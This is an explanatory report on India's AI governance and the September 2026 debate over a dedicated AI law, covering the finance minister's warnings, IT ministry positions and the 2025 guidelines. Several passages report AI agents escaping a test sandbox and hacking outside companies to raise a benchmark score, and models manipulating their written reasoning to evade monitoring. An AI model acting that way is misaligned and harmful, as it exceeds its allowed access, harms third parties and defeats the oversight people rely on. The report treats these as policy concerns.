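# India's warnings about AI and its debate over a dedicated AI law, September 2026

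## How India governed AI before September 2026, and what raised the alarm

India has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Courts and regulators apply older statutes to it, industry regulators add their own rules, and the government has offered voluntary guidelines since November 2025. In September 2026, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the top civil servant in the IT ministry, S. Krishnan, publicly warned of AI dangers ranging from fraud to human extinction. The government was signalling at the time that it might need a dedicated AI law after all, meaning a single statute for AI across all sectors.

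The debate uses a few technical terms. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as browsers, code or payment systems. For example, a program that compares fares, fills in a passenger's details and pays for the ticket is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends a flight is not. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or, even if everyone survives, a permanent loss of human control over AI.

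### Who decides

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, or MeitY, leads on AI policy. Ashwini Vaishnaw is its minister, and Krishnan, as secretary, runs its civil service. Sitharaman's finance ministry drafts the laws for banks, insurers and markets but does not write AI policy. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, supervises banks and payments and can issue binding directions without a new law. Other regulators do similar work for securities and insurance. Companies must report cyber incidents to the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In).

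A dedicated AI law would have to pass both houses of Parliament, the Lok Sabha and the Rajya Sabha. Members had raised the subject well before the alarm of 2026. On 6 December 2024, Rajeev Shukla asked the government in the Rajya Sabha whether it planned a law to regulate AI, and MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024) includes his question. On 30 March 2026, both houses received *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

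### The AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports that the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled them that day with Krishnan present. Press accounts disagree on the date, and IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) implies a 2026 release. The confusion may come from the government's own information office. The Press Information Bureau's explainer *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), dated 15 February 2026, described the Guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", a conference that New Delhi was about to host.

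After an earlier committee wrote a draft and opened it to public comment, MeitY set up a second committee in July 2025 to review the comments and finish the text. Balaraman Ravindran, of the engineering institute IIT Madras, chaired it, and its members included ministry officials, a Microsoft researcher and a partner in a law firm. The law firm JSA traces all seven of the committee's principles to the report of an RBI committee on AI in finance, known as FREE-AI.

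The committee called the principles "sutras":

1. Trust is the foundation. Without it, the committee argued, the benefits of AI will not arrive at scale.
2. People first. Humans should keep meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible.
3. Innovation over restraint. Other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
4. Fairness and equity. Developers should avoid bias, above all against marginalised communities.
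5. Accountability. Developers and deployers should stay visible and answer for what they do, according to their function and the risk of harm.
6. Understandable by design. Users and regulators should get clear explanations, as far as the technology allows.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability. Systems should detect anomalies and give early warning of harm.

The third principle sets the general approach by placing the burden of justification on regulators who want to restrain a product rather than on companies that want to release one. The phrase "other things being equal" allows exceptions, though, and a credible risk of catastrophe would presumably be one.

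The recommendations fall into six areas.

| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Widen access to computing power and data; connect AI to India's public digital systems, such as those for identity and payments |
| Capacity building | Train officials, police and the public |
| Policy and regulation | Build on existing laws, review them for gaps, and amend them on points such as liability and copyright |
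| Risk mitigation | Classify AI risks for Indian conditions; record AI incidents nationally; encourage voluntary safeguards; require human oversight in sensitive sectors |
| Accountability | Scale duties to function and risk; explain how current laws apply; give users a working complaints channel |
| Institutions | Create two coordinating bodies and fund a safety institute |

The AI Governance Group, the first of the two coordinating bodies, would align policy across ministries and regulators, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The AI Safety Institute would do research, draft standards and testing methods, and give regulators technical guidance. As the committee described them, none of these bodies would license models or fine companies. Enforcement stays with the existing regulators.

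The Guidelines are not binding either. Krishnan said at the launch that "our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible". The committee acknowledged, according to the Press Information Bureau's February summary of its findings, that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable and that the law is not clear enough about how developers, deployers and users should share liability. It recommended clarifying and amending existing statutes, chiefly the Information Technology Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and called for more predictable enforcement.

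The government took the same position in Parliament on 19 December 2025, when Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, told the Rajya Sabha that under the Guidelines "a new horizontal AI law is not required at this stage" (a horizontal law would cover every sector). The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) reports the statement, which also confirms that the Guidelines create no new statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. The release's headline is hard to reconcile with this, because a voluntary document cannot stop anybody from deploying a high-risk system. Any such restriction must come from older laws and sector regulators.

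The words "at this stage" left room for a later law. The committee's action plan calls for a review of legal gaps in the short term, amendments in the medium term and, in the long term, new laws to deal with emerging risks and capabilities. So when MeitY began to move towards legislation in July 2026, as IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported, it was bringing forward a step that its own framework had left for later. The 2025 framework had also listed loss of control over AI systems as a risk and called for mandatory human oversight in critical sectors to guard against it, although extreme risks took up only a few lines in a document mostly about adoption.

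### The summer before the warnings

Those risks reached front pages because of events abroad, mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build frontier models. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let the whole world pause AI development together. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. The two were Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own models around the same time.

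Nobody had told the agents to attack those companies, so the episode mattered more than an ordinary security breach. It was a recorded case of AI systems acting far outside their instructions and harming third parties. It did not show that such systems could threaten humanity, and the people who raised the alarm in September based their arguments as much on where the technology was heading as on what it had done. By then, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

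OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took up that argument on 6 September. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) predicts that AI systems will increasingly drive their own development and calls for "extreme caution" in response. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. The difficulty he described is alignment, or getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. Training can produce good behaviour in the situations it covers, but nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in new ones. OpenAI's main check has been to read the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, but Pachocki reported that the company can rely on this less and less. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

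Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He thought the best argument against slowing down was that defenders would need their own powerful AI to protect infrastructure from hostile agents.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Two days later, on Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The 27-year-old had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with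 our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway because they believed any rival who got there first would be less careful.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Researchers had left AI companies with grim warnings before, including Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's former head of safeguards research, in February (Euronews, *A gamble with our lives*, 2026). This time, current Anthropic employees agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10% and wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another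 safety team there, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more worried they are. Hubinger's reply drew 40.2 million views, against 24.1 million for the post it answered, according to view counts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026).

Researchers elsewhere shared the concern. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to estimate the probability of extinction but called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told the BBC on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the risk.

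Such figures are personal judgements, and there is no track record to test them against. They were also less novel than the coverage suggested. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from AI, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control. Hubinger's similar estimate is considerably more alarming, however, because it covers only ten years and the survey set no such limit.

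Some critics argued that the laboratories were talking up their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour the companies already in the lead, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both firms were preparing to sell shares to the public, so the suspicion had some basis. It fits Coxon poorly, since he had just quit, and Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that he would give up his own shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Security specialists told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Their objection is more useful because a government can accept it without taking any view on extinction.

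### OpenAI's offer to slow down, and Trump's reply

On 9 September OpenAI turned its chief scientist's concerns into company policy. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the firm would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe. Lehane also asked the US Congress for mandatory safety rules and other governments for compatible standards on when development should halt. The promise was conditional and did not pause development. The day before, OpenAI had told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public one. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

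US President Donald Trump rejected all of this on Monday 14 September. He posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail the technology needs is a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he said limits on AI would please only China. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The critics who suspected hype had assumed the opposite, that regulation would make the same companies richer. These arguments about who gains from regulation don't address whether the agents can be controlled.

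Mathrubhumi (2026) brought the story to Indian readers almost at once, quoting Coxon's thread by 9:50 a.m. Indian time on 9 September, including his suggestion that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. IT ministry sources spoke to reporters on 21 September. *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), a Press Trust of India report in Business Standard, presented their remarks alongside the researchers' warnings and Washington's refusal to slow down.

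## Sitharaman's view: institutions must answer for what AI does

Nirmala Sitharaman gave her warning on Friday 11 September 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She was closing the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai, a yearly fair for financial technology firms, according to Amar Ujala's *मुंबई* (2026). It was an odd place to raise concerns about AI agents, because "Agentic AI" came first in the fair's official theme. PIB's *7th Global Fintech Fest 2026* (2026), a Press Information Bureau factsheet, describes agentic AI as letting financial systems "sense, decide, and act in real time". Prime Minister Narendra Modi had called for harnessing it in his address at the inauguration, though with "top-notch cyber security", according to PMINDIA (2026).

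Sitharaman asked both the banks that use AI and the laboratories that build it who is accountable when it goes wrong, but she did not ask the industry to stop.

### From fraud to rogue AI

Sitharaman called AI a "double-edged sword". Banks can use it to catch fraud, but attackers can also use it to automate larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks. Business Standard's *FM calls for AI safeguards to keep pace with rapid technology evolution* (2026) reports that she thought technology could also repair weaknesses it had created, provided safeguards evolved as quickly as the risks.

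Much of Sitharaman's worry was about speed. She warned that AI could let fraud, cyberattacks and other failures spread faster than ever before, according to The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026). India is heavily exposed to such failures. Its instant-payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), handled 24.5 billion transactions in August 2026 by PIB's count, or about 790 million a day. If many banks relied on the same faulty AI tool, the damage could reach many accounts before anyone noticed. Sitharaman called this kind of danger "systemic fragility", meaning a weakness in the financial system as a whole rather than in one firm.

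She also warned about AI's influence on elections. Syed (2026), in *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Warns of AI Influencing Elections*, reports that she was concerned about agentic AI and large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Kumar (2026), in the Telugu report *ఎన్నికల ఫలితాలపై AI ప్రభావం*, explains that software can track what a person watches, reacts to and cares about, and then choose content for that person alone. In a political campaign, this could sway voters without their noticing, and she thought it might eventually change results.

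This differs from the more familiar problem of faked videos because a politician can deny a fake that circulates widely, but nobody else has the chance to reply to a message that only one voter sees. The danger is plausible but has not been demonstrated. The press accounts don't mention her citing an election that AI had changed, and the effect of tailored messages on votes is hard to measure.

Sitharaman also spoke about the laboratories, which was surprising for a finance minister at a trade fair. She referred to Coxon's resignation and asked whether there was a case for examining the warning closely, "or do we simply assume the risk is overstatement?" She said she was raising it to stress institutional accountability, not to cause alarm. She did not say she believed the warning, and she gave no estimate of the risk. But her wording leans towards taking it seriously, since "simply assume"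 makes dismissing the warning sound lazy.

She then asked who in the global AI industry would reassure the public, and who would demonstrate that safeguards were keeping pace. Any company can offer reassurance in a press release, but demonstrating that safeguards are keeping pace requires evidence that outsiders can check. OpenAI's chief scientist had conceded five days earlier that the main safety problems remained unsolved, so the best-informed answer to her second question was that nobody could do so yet.

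She concluded that unless safeguards arrive quickly and are kept up to date, society will have to deal with AI "going rogue". She called this "an unsustainable distribution of risk". The companies that build frontier models gain from moving fast, while the losses from a serious failure would fall mostly on people who own no shares in them and had no say in the decision. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and governments usually respond by shifting it back onto whoever creates it, for example by making companies liable for damage or requiring them to carry insurance. Similarly, banking regulators make banks hold capital so that shareholders lose money before depositors do.

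The press accounts do not report Sitharaman proposing any of these remedies, which would only partly fit the case she raised. No company could pay compensation for human extinction, or even for a long failure of a national payment system, so a government has to prevent harms of that size.

### What she asked institutions to do

Her central rule was that "AI may assist judgement, but responsibility must remain human and institutional". Under this rule, a bank whose software wrongly refuses someone a loan must answer for the refusal and cannot refer the customer to the software's supplier instead.

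The more serious the consequences of a decision, she said, the greater the need for review, explanation and appeal. A poor suggestion for a savings product might need little of this, but a frozen account would need a reason and a person with the power to unfreeze it. Explanation is the hardest of these to provide, because developers often cannot say why a large model produced a particular answer. The AI Governance Guidelines allow for that limit, but Sitharaman did not in her reported remarks. Read strictly, her rule demands more than the government's own framework, because it would keep banks from making their most consequential decisions with models they cannot explain.

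She wanted higher-risk uses to face more scrutiny before deployment and for as long as they are in use. Continued scrutiny matters because a test before launch covers only the situations the testers thought of. Suppliers also update their models and criminals learn how to fool them, so a system that was safe at launch may not stay safe.

Sitharaman also called for built-in checks, human oversight and "circuit breakers", the stock exchange term for rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. For a payment agent, the equivalent might be a limit that cuts it off if it suddenly starts sending money to hundreds of new accounts, until a person has reviewed what happened. A circuit breaker can work without anyone understanding why the agent misbehaved, but someone has to choose the threshold, and the agent must be unable to get around it. The press accounts don't show her discussing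 either point, and the second is a practical concern after the summer's escapes from test environments.

Sitharaman said boards and senior managers should stop leaving AI to their technology teams. They should know where their institution uses AI, which decisions it influences, what data it relies on and what could go wrong if it fails. This was probably her most practical demand, because a bank could begin such an inventory without waiting for Parliament to act.

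She applied the same test to regulators, and added that they need to know where their duties begin and end. Prokerala's *FM Sitharaman urges RBI to 'sharpen capability' of digital Rupee platform* (2026), which carries an IANS report, says that she asked financial regulators, competition authorities, data-protection authorities and cybersecurity agencies for a reliable way to coordinate. She said no financial activity should escape oversight merely because it sits between two sectors or reaches customers through a technology platform. For example, a shopping app that uses an AI agent to arrange loans from a partner bank could concern all four kinds of authority, and each might assume that another was watching it.

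### Why she called avoiding AI a risk

Sitharaman argued that avoiding AI would not protect institutions, because those that rely entirely on older systems could become less capable and less competitive, and might eventually disappear. Business Standard quotes her as saying that the real choice was between "responsible adoption and well-managed adoption", rather than between adopting AI and avoiding it. The Hitavada reports the same contrast, although the two are hardly alternatives. She presumably meant to contrast responsible adoption with careless adoption.

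The argument from fraud supports her better than the argument from competition. If criminals automate their attacks, a bank whose staff check suspicious payments by hand will fall behind, and its customers will lose money. In that case, refusing AI does make people less safe. Competition is also a reason for caution, because a bank that fears losing business to a rival may put an agent to work before it is ready. Coxon had described much the same pressure among the laboratories.

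Her answer was that institutions should decide use by use where AI creates value, where it creates material risk, and which safeguards each application needs. This is sensible advice for a bank, but it is less helpful for frontier models, whose developers cannot list all the uses in advance.

### A platform for Indian firms abroad

Sitharaman also suggested a "federated industry platform" to give Indian technology companies a collective voice in international discussions of regulation. She noted that AI and financial services cross borders, while the laws on data, licensing, cybersecurity, tax and consumer protection remain largely national. An Indian company expanding abroad has to deal with many sets of rules, and a small one may not be able to afford the lawyers.

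According to The Hitavada, the platform could talk to foreign governments and regulators and look for ways that countries' standards could work together. It could also help members obtain licences, earn money from their intellectual property and find partners. Members could share cybersecurity and data practices, the only one of these activities that bears directly on safety. The platform would mainly help Indian firms meet, and perhaps influence, other countries' rules, and would not make foreign laboratories answerable to India.

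Her remarks on tax came closer to that. She said technology companies must pay tax where they earn their profits, and "it cannot be that a company pays in one place and nowhere else". A government could extend the same principle to safety by requiring companies that profit from Indian users to meet Indian standards, but she did not propose this in the reported speech.

### What had changed since October 2025

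Sitharaman had also spoken about AI at the previous year's event, on 7 October 2025, mostly about impersonation. She had seen several deepfakes (AI-made videos that imitate a real person) of herself online. IANS's *I’ve seen several deepfake videos of myself, time to boost cyber defences* (2025) reports her view that the new fraud was less about breaching firewalls than about "hacking trust". Criminals were cloning voices and identities, so she asked financial technology firms to strengthen their risk management.

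That speech described remedies that were already working. The securities regulator, SEBI, and the operator of UPI had introduced special payment addresses for registered brokers and mutual funds, so that an investor could tell a real broker from an impostor. Brokers serving over 90% of investors had adopted them, as had every mutual fund. Another service, SEBI Check, let investors verify a firm's bank details before sending money.

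In the 2025 speech, the wrongdoer was always a person. Sitharaman said technology can never be "truly mastered", according to The Week's *GIFT City launches real-time foreign currency settlement system* (2025), but her point was that nobody should turn it into a weapon. By September 2026 she was also talking about AI that escapes control with no criminal behind it, and about the duties of the companies that build it. The danger she described was much larger than in 2025, but her remedies were vaguer, and none was as concrete as a verified payment address.

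Other parts were older than the coverage implied. Informist's *AI may be double-sided sword, need to control it for good* (2025) reports that she had already called AI a "double-sided sword" at an event of the government think tank NITI Aayog on 15 September 2025. She said that if technology sprints, regulation should sprint too, and she wanted a soft touch. Chitravanshi and Saha, in *In AI world, regulation must keep pace with tech*, quote her as opposing regulation that "literally wipes off the technology itself". A year later she still opposed blocking innovation out of fear, so the laboratory warnings had added to her list of risks without changing her general approach. Official concern did not begin with Coxon either. In August 2026 the government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, had called for a proactive approach to AI safety in finance, according to IANS's *CEA Nageswaran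 urges proactive AI safeguards in financial sector amid rising adoption* (2026).

### What the speech left open

In the press accounts, Sitharaman proposed no statute and did not say who would punish institutions that ignored her. Kumar comes closest to reporting a call for new rules, paraphrasing her as saying that the use of AI in sensitive matters such as personal data, money and elections needs clear regulation. The paraphrase leaves open whether she meant a new law or better use of existing ones. She also said she had discussed with the RBI whether a regulatory approach could deal with emerging AI risks without stifling innovation. She welcomed the RBI's recognition of a self-regulatory organisation for financial technology, according to Prabhasakshi's *Global Fintech Fest में बोलीं Nirmala Sitharaman* (2026). Such a body can promote good conduct among its members, but it is not an AI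 regulator.

Her power to get what she asked for also varies a great deal from one demand to the next.

| What she wanted | Who would have to act | What a finance minister can do |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that understand their AI | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A good deal: financial regulators can demand it |
| Review, explanation and appeal | Any institution that uses AI for serious decisions | A good deal in finance, little in hospitals or hiring |
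| Circuit breakers | Financial firms and payment operators | A good deal, once someone defines them |
| Clear duties among regulators | Several ministries and agencies | Something: she chairs the financial regulators' council |
| Protection of elections | The Election Commission, parties and online platforms | Very little |
| Evidence that safeguards keep pace | Frontier laboratories, mostly American | Very little |

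Sitharaman's strongest demands concern the most ordinary dangers, and the RBI could make several of them binding on banks. She could only ask questions about rogue AI, the subject that made headlines.

The two halves of her argument also do not fully fit together. Making institutions responsible for the AI they use works well when a bank's own system harms a customer, but less well when the AI belongs to somebody else. Hugging Face, for instance, had not deployed the OpenAI agents that attacked it. An Indian bank could follow all of Sitharaman's advice to boards and still suffer a similar attack. Its circuit breakers might limit the damage, but the responsibility she wanted to assign would lie with a company abroad.

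It would be unfair to blame her much for this, because a finance minister would not normally announce another ministry's bill at a trade fair. But she could make the subject respectable. After 11 September it was harder for anyone in the Indian government to treat the laboratories' warnings as a purely American quarrel, because one of its most senior ministers had publicly asked whether they deserved a closer look.

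### Reactions and follow-up

Nine days after the speech, Chatterjee (2026), in *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, described it as a sign that India's conversation about AI was changing. That conversation had been mostly about computing power, start-ups and the ambition to become an AI superpower, and safety was often an awkward subject. Chatterjee agreed with Sitharaman that safety and adoption go together, and argued that if a country ignores safety, its people and businesses may be less willing to use AI. Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer quoted in the article, wanted to go further than the minister. Mali said that India may not be building frontier models, "but India can certainly become the victim of one", and that regulation should therefore cover what AI can do by itself as well as what it says.

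Sitharaman had asked whether to examine the warning or assume that it was overstated. Three days after the speech, Donald Trump bluntly took the second view and called the danger a hoax, though he was not replying to her.

Sitharaman soon went back to promoting AI. On 26 September she told an alumni conference in Bengaluru that India's next large infrastructure investments should focus on AI, chips and quantum computing, and that small firms needed AI to compete globally. IANS's *AI, semiconductors, quantum computing to drive next phase of India’s infrastructure* (2026) mentions no warning about safety in its account of the speech. The speech is consistent with what she had said in Mumbai about the risk of not adopting AI, but it suggests that she expected to promote AI more often than warn about it.

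On 23 October Sitharaman chaired a meeting of the Financial Stability and Development Council, which brings India's financial regulators together. Business Standard's *FSDC flags AI boom, rising global bond yields as financial stability risks* (2026) reports that the council named the "AI boom" among the risks to watch, along with geopolitical uncertainty and rising bond yields. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably refers to heavy investment in AI and the chance of a crash, rather than to systems escaping control. The members agreed to coordinate more closely, and Sitharaman urged them to meet more often and on a fixed schedule. They also took note of a cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector, which regulators and security agencies had drawn up with MeitY and two departments of her ministry.

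## The IT ministry's view: the danger is real, but India need not pause

A week after Sitharaman asked whether the laboratories' warning deserved a closer look, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's secretary, accepted that the danger exists. Business Today reported his view on 18 September in *AI’s existential risk is real, but India must harness its productivity gains* (2026). The phrase "existential risk is real" comes from the headline and may be blunter than what Krishnan said.

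Even in a milder form, this was an unusual concession for a serving official. Four days earlier, Donald Trump had called the danger a hoax. Some Indian policy analysts also used to think very differently. Reddy (2017), a research analyst at the think tank Carnegie India, wrote that AI would not go "rogue" in the near future, and that talk of a theoretical existential risk must not blind policymakers to real issues such as surveillance and predictive policing.

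Krishnan also said that the government's position on regulation was evolving and that it was considering AI governance groups. The AI Governance Guidelines had recommended such a group ten months earlier. Rakesh Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reports that Krishnan had already suggested in July that India might need a dedicated law. Later that month, he pointed out that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some frontier models, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

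### The briefing of 21 September

Asked on Monday 21 September whether India was considering a slower pace, unnamed IT ministry officials told the Press Trust of India that the country was "not at the frontier end of it" and had "no reason" to pause any of its research. It is unclear whether Krishnan was among the officials. They said that the trouble was coming from frontier models, which India had never necessarily meant to build, and that it wanted applications and models that would work for its own people. They were still worried about safety and promised tighter rules on reporting incidents.

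According to the same Business Standard report, their minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the previous Thursday that every new technology brings risks, so regulation always has a role, and that its main purpose is "user safety". He thought AI was harder to make safe than nuclear technology because people can more easily imagine how to handle a physical hazard.

User safety covers less than the danger Krishnan had acknowledged. It applies when a chatbot gives a user harmful advice, but a system that escaped human control could hurt people who had never used AI.

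### The argument, step by step

Taken together, the remarks of 18 and 21 September amount to the following argument, although nobody in the ministry set it out this way:

1. The extreme danger comes from research that makes frontier models more capable.
2. India does not do that research. It builds applications, and models suited to its own needs.
3. A pause reduces the danger only if it stops work that contributes to it.
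4. So an Indian pause would do little or nothing to reduce the danger.
5. India's own AI work promises gains in productivity, and a pause would delay them.
6. So India should not pause its own work.

The reasoning is sound if the first three steps are true, because India would then lose something by pausing and the world would gain almost nothing. The argument does not depend on how large the danger is, since stopping harmless work would be pointless whether or not a catastrophe was likely elsewhere.

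*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reports a similar view from analysts: India is not yet pushing the frontier of AI, so its more immediate concern is wider adoption and managing its consequences. That is fair, although a less immediate problem can still be more serious.

The first step leaves out part of the danger. Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) sorts doomsday scenarios into two broad categories. In one, a self-improving superintelligence comes to control people, and in the other, the harm comes from how people use AI. Indian research at its present level has little bearing on the first, but the second requires only a capable model and somebody willing to misuse it. An application built in India on a foreign model could be enough.

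The second step holds today because India is behind, but the ministry is working to narrow the gap. In December 2025 Krishnan said that India was not competing for dominance in computing power or core AI technology, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations*. The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was saying there was "no other option" but to build domestic capacity in models, data and computing. None of this is a frontier programme. But India cannot rely on being behind forever if it keeps adding to its own models and computers, and the officials are not reported to have named a level of capability at which their answer would change.

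The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because few people had asked the ministry for the kind of pause it was turning down. Jacob Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, and Anthropic had asked for a way to pause development worldwide, but neither was thinking mainly of Indian companies that write software for farmers or clinics. The ministry left open the harder questions of whether India should support limits on the American and Chinese laboratories, and whether Indian banks, hospitals and power companies should be slower to install those laboratories' agents.

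### Models that India uses but did not build

India is far from the AI frontier but still uses frontier models. In June, Krishnan held talks in Washington to seek protection against abrupt cut-offs, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He said India could not integrate models such as Anthropic's Claude into its digital infrastructure if the supply might suddenly stop. The sectors under consideration included healthcare and agriculture. Seth's *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (2026) reports that, according to New Delhi, Washington had pledged continued access after restrictions involving Anthropic. Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries seeking more secure AI supply chains.

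In June the ministry wanted to build American models into Indian public systems. In September its officials treated the risks of such models as a reason why other countries might pause. The two positions are compatible. India has no reason to stop developing its own models because an American developer finds a danger in one of its models. But it does have a reason to test American models before using them in public systems, and the argument against a pause does not show that India can skip that testing.

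Dependence also makes a faulty model harder to remove. If a state health service handled its appointments and records through a foreign agent, officials who discovered a dangerous fault would have to either leave the agent running or stop the service. A guarantee against American cut-offs does not protect India from faults in the model, and the stronger the guarantee, the more services are likely to end up in this position.

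*What India's Green Revolution teaches us about AI adoption*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a parallel with the 1960s, when India relied heavily on American food aid and the United States used that aid as leverage when famine struck in 1965 and 1966. Krishnan's worry about cut-offs is similar, and the answer he gave in July, domestic capacity, resembles India's eventual answer for grain. But that capacity takes years to build, and Indian institutions are adopting foreign models now.

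It is also hard to separate applications from frontier models, as the ministry's argument requires. Many of the most capable applications run on a frontier model made by someone else. Ajay Kumar, in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), adds that a system's abilities can grow while its job stays the same. His example is a customer-service AI that acquires the ability to find and correct errors in an organisation on its own. A company that bought a low-risk product would then have an agent making changes to its business. Kumar argues that regulators who look only at how a system is used would miss this, so they should also keep assessing what it can do.

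A government can act on all this without stopping any research. On 28 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that Britain's minister for AI had responded to the extinction warnings by calling on countries to "harden and build defenses". Krishnan had already recommended some ordinary parts of such a defence in July: stronger controls over identity and access, more resilient software and hardware, and plans to keep services running through an attack. These measures help against both criminals and runaway agents, so they make sense even if the talk of extinction is overblown. They would be much less useful against an AI far more capable than the people defending the system.

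### What AI might do for Indian productivity

Krishnan had argued for AI's productivity benefits before the September warnings. In the December 2025 remarks that Storyboard18 reported, he named agriculture, manufacturing, healthcare and finance as areas where AI could assist human workers, and called the resulting gains essential to India's goal of becoming a developed nation by 2047. A ministry statement in May also listed better government and wider access to financial services as benefits, according to IANS's *AI can boost productivity, governance, financial inclusion in India* (2026).

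He has gone further and said that India can gain far more productivity from AI than other countries can. The trade report *AI to boost productivity significantly in India says MeitY secretary* includes this claim and another, that India will lose fewer jobs because white-collar work makes up a small share of its employment. He told an industry conference that AI threatens cognitive work above all, which puts white-collar workers at the greatest risk, according to Outlook Business' *AI poses highest risk to white-collar jobs, focus must be on upskilling*.

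These claims are in some tension. If AI is best at office work and India has relatively few office workers, the country should expect fewer lost jobs, but also smaller direct gains from speeding up office work. Large gains would have to come from elsewhere. In Careers360, Krishnan says the real impact will come from applications built for particular sectors and uses, which will take large numbers of trained people to build and deploy. He also expects people to keep checking the output, because it still contains fabricated information. NDTV's *India's IT Secretary Says Humans Must Always Remain In The Loop* reports the same condition. Human checking is a sensible safeguard, but it takes up some of the time the software saves.

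The government report *AI for Viksit Bharat* ("AI for a developed India", NITI Aayog, 2025) estimates that faster adoption of AI across industries could supply 30–35% of the increase in growth that India needs. Using AI to transform research and development could supply at least another 20–30%. Together, these would account for roughly half to two-thirds of the increase.

These projections of what AI could contribute assume that industries adopt it widely and that it works well. They don't measure what Indian firms have gained so far or show whether the gains will arrive.

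Opinion in the Indian press is divided. Founding Fuel's *India Is Asking the Wrong Question About AI* argues that India has too little automation and that a middle-income economy benefits more from raising everyday productivity than from the prestige of frontier models. This is a stronger version of the ministry's case, since it treats slow adoption as the main danger. Deccan Herald's *When India's AI turn meets labour realities* is more doubtful, citing global projections that overall gains will be incremental, at least in the medium term, while the effects on particular groups of workers may be significant.

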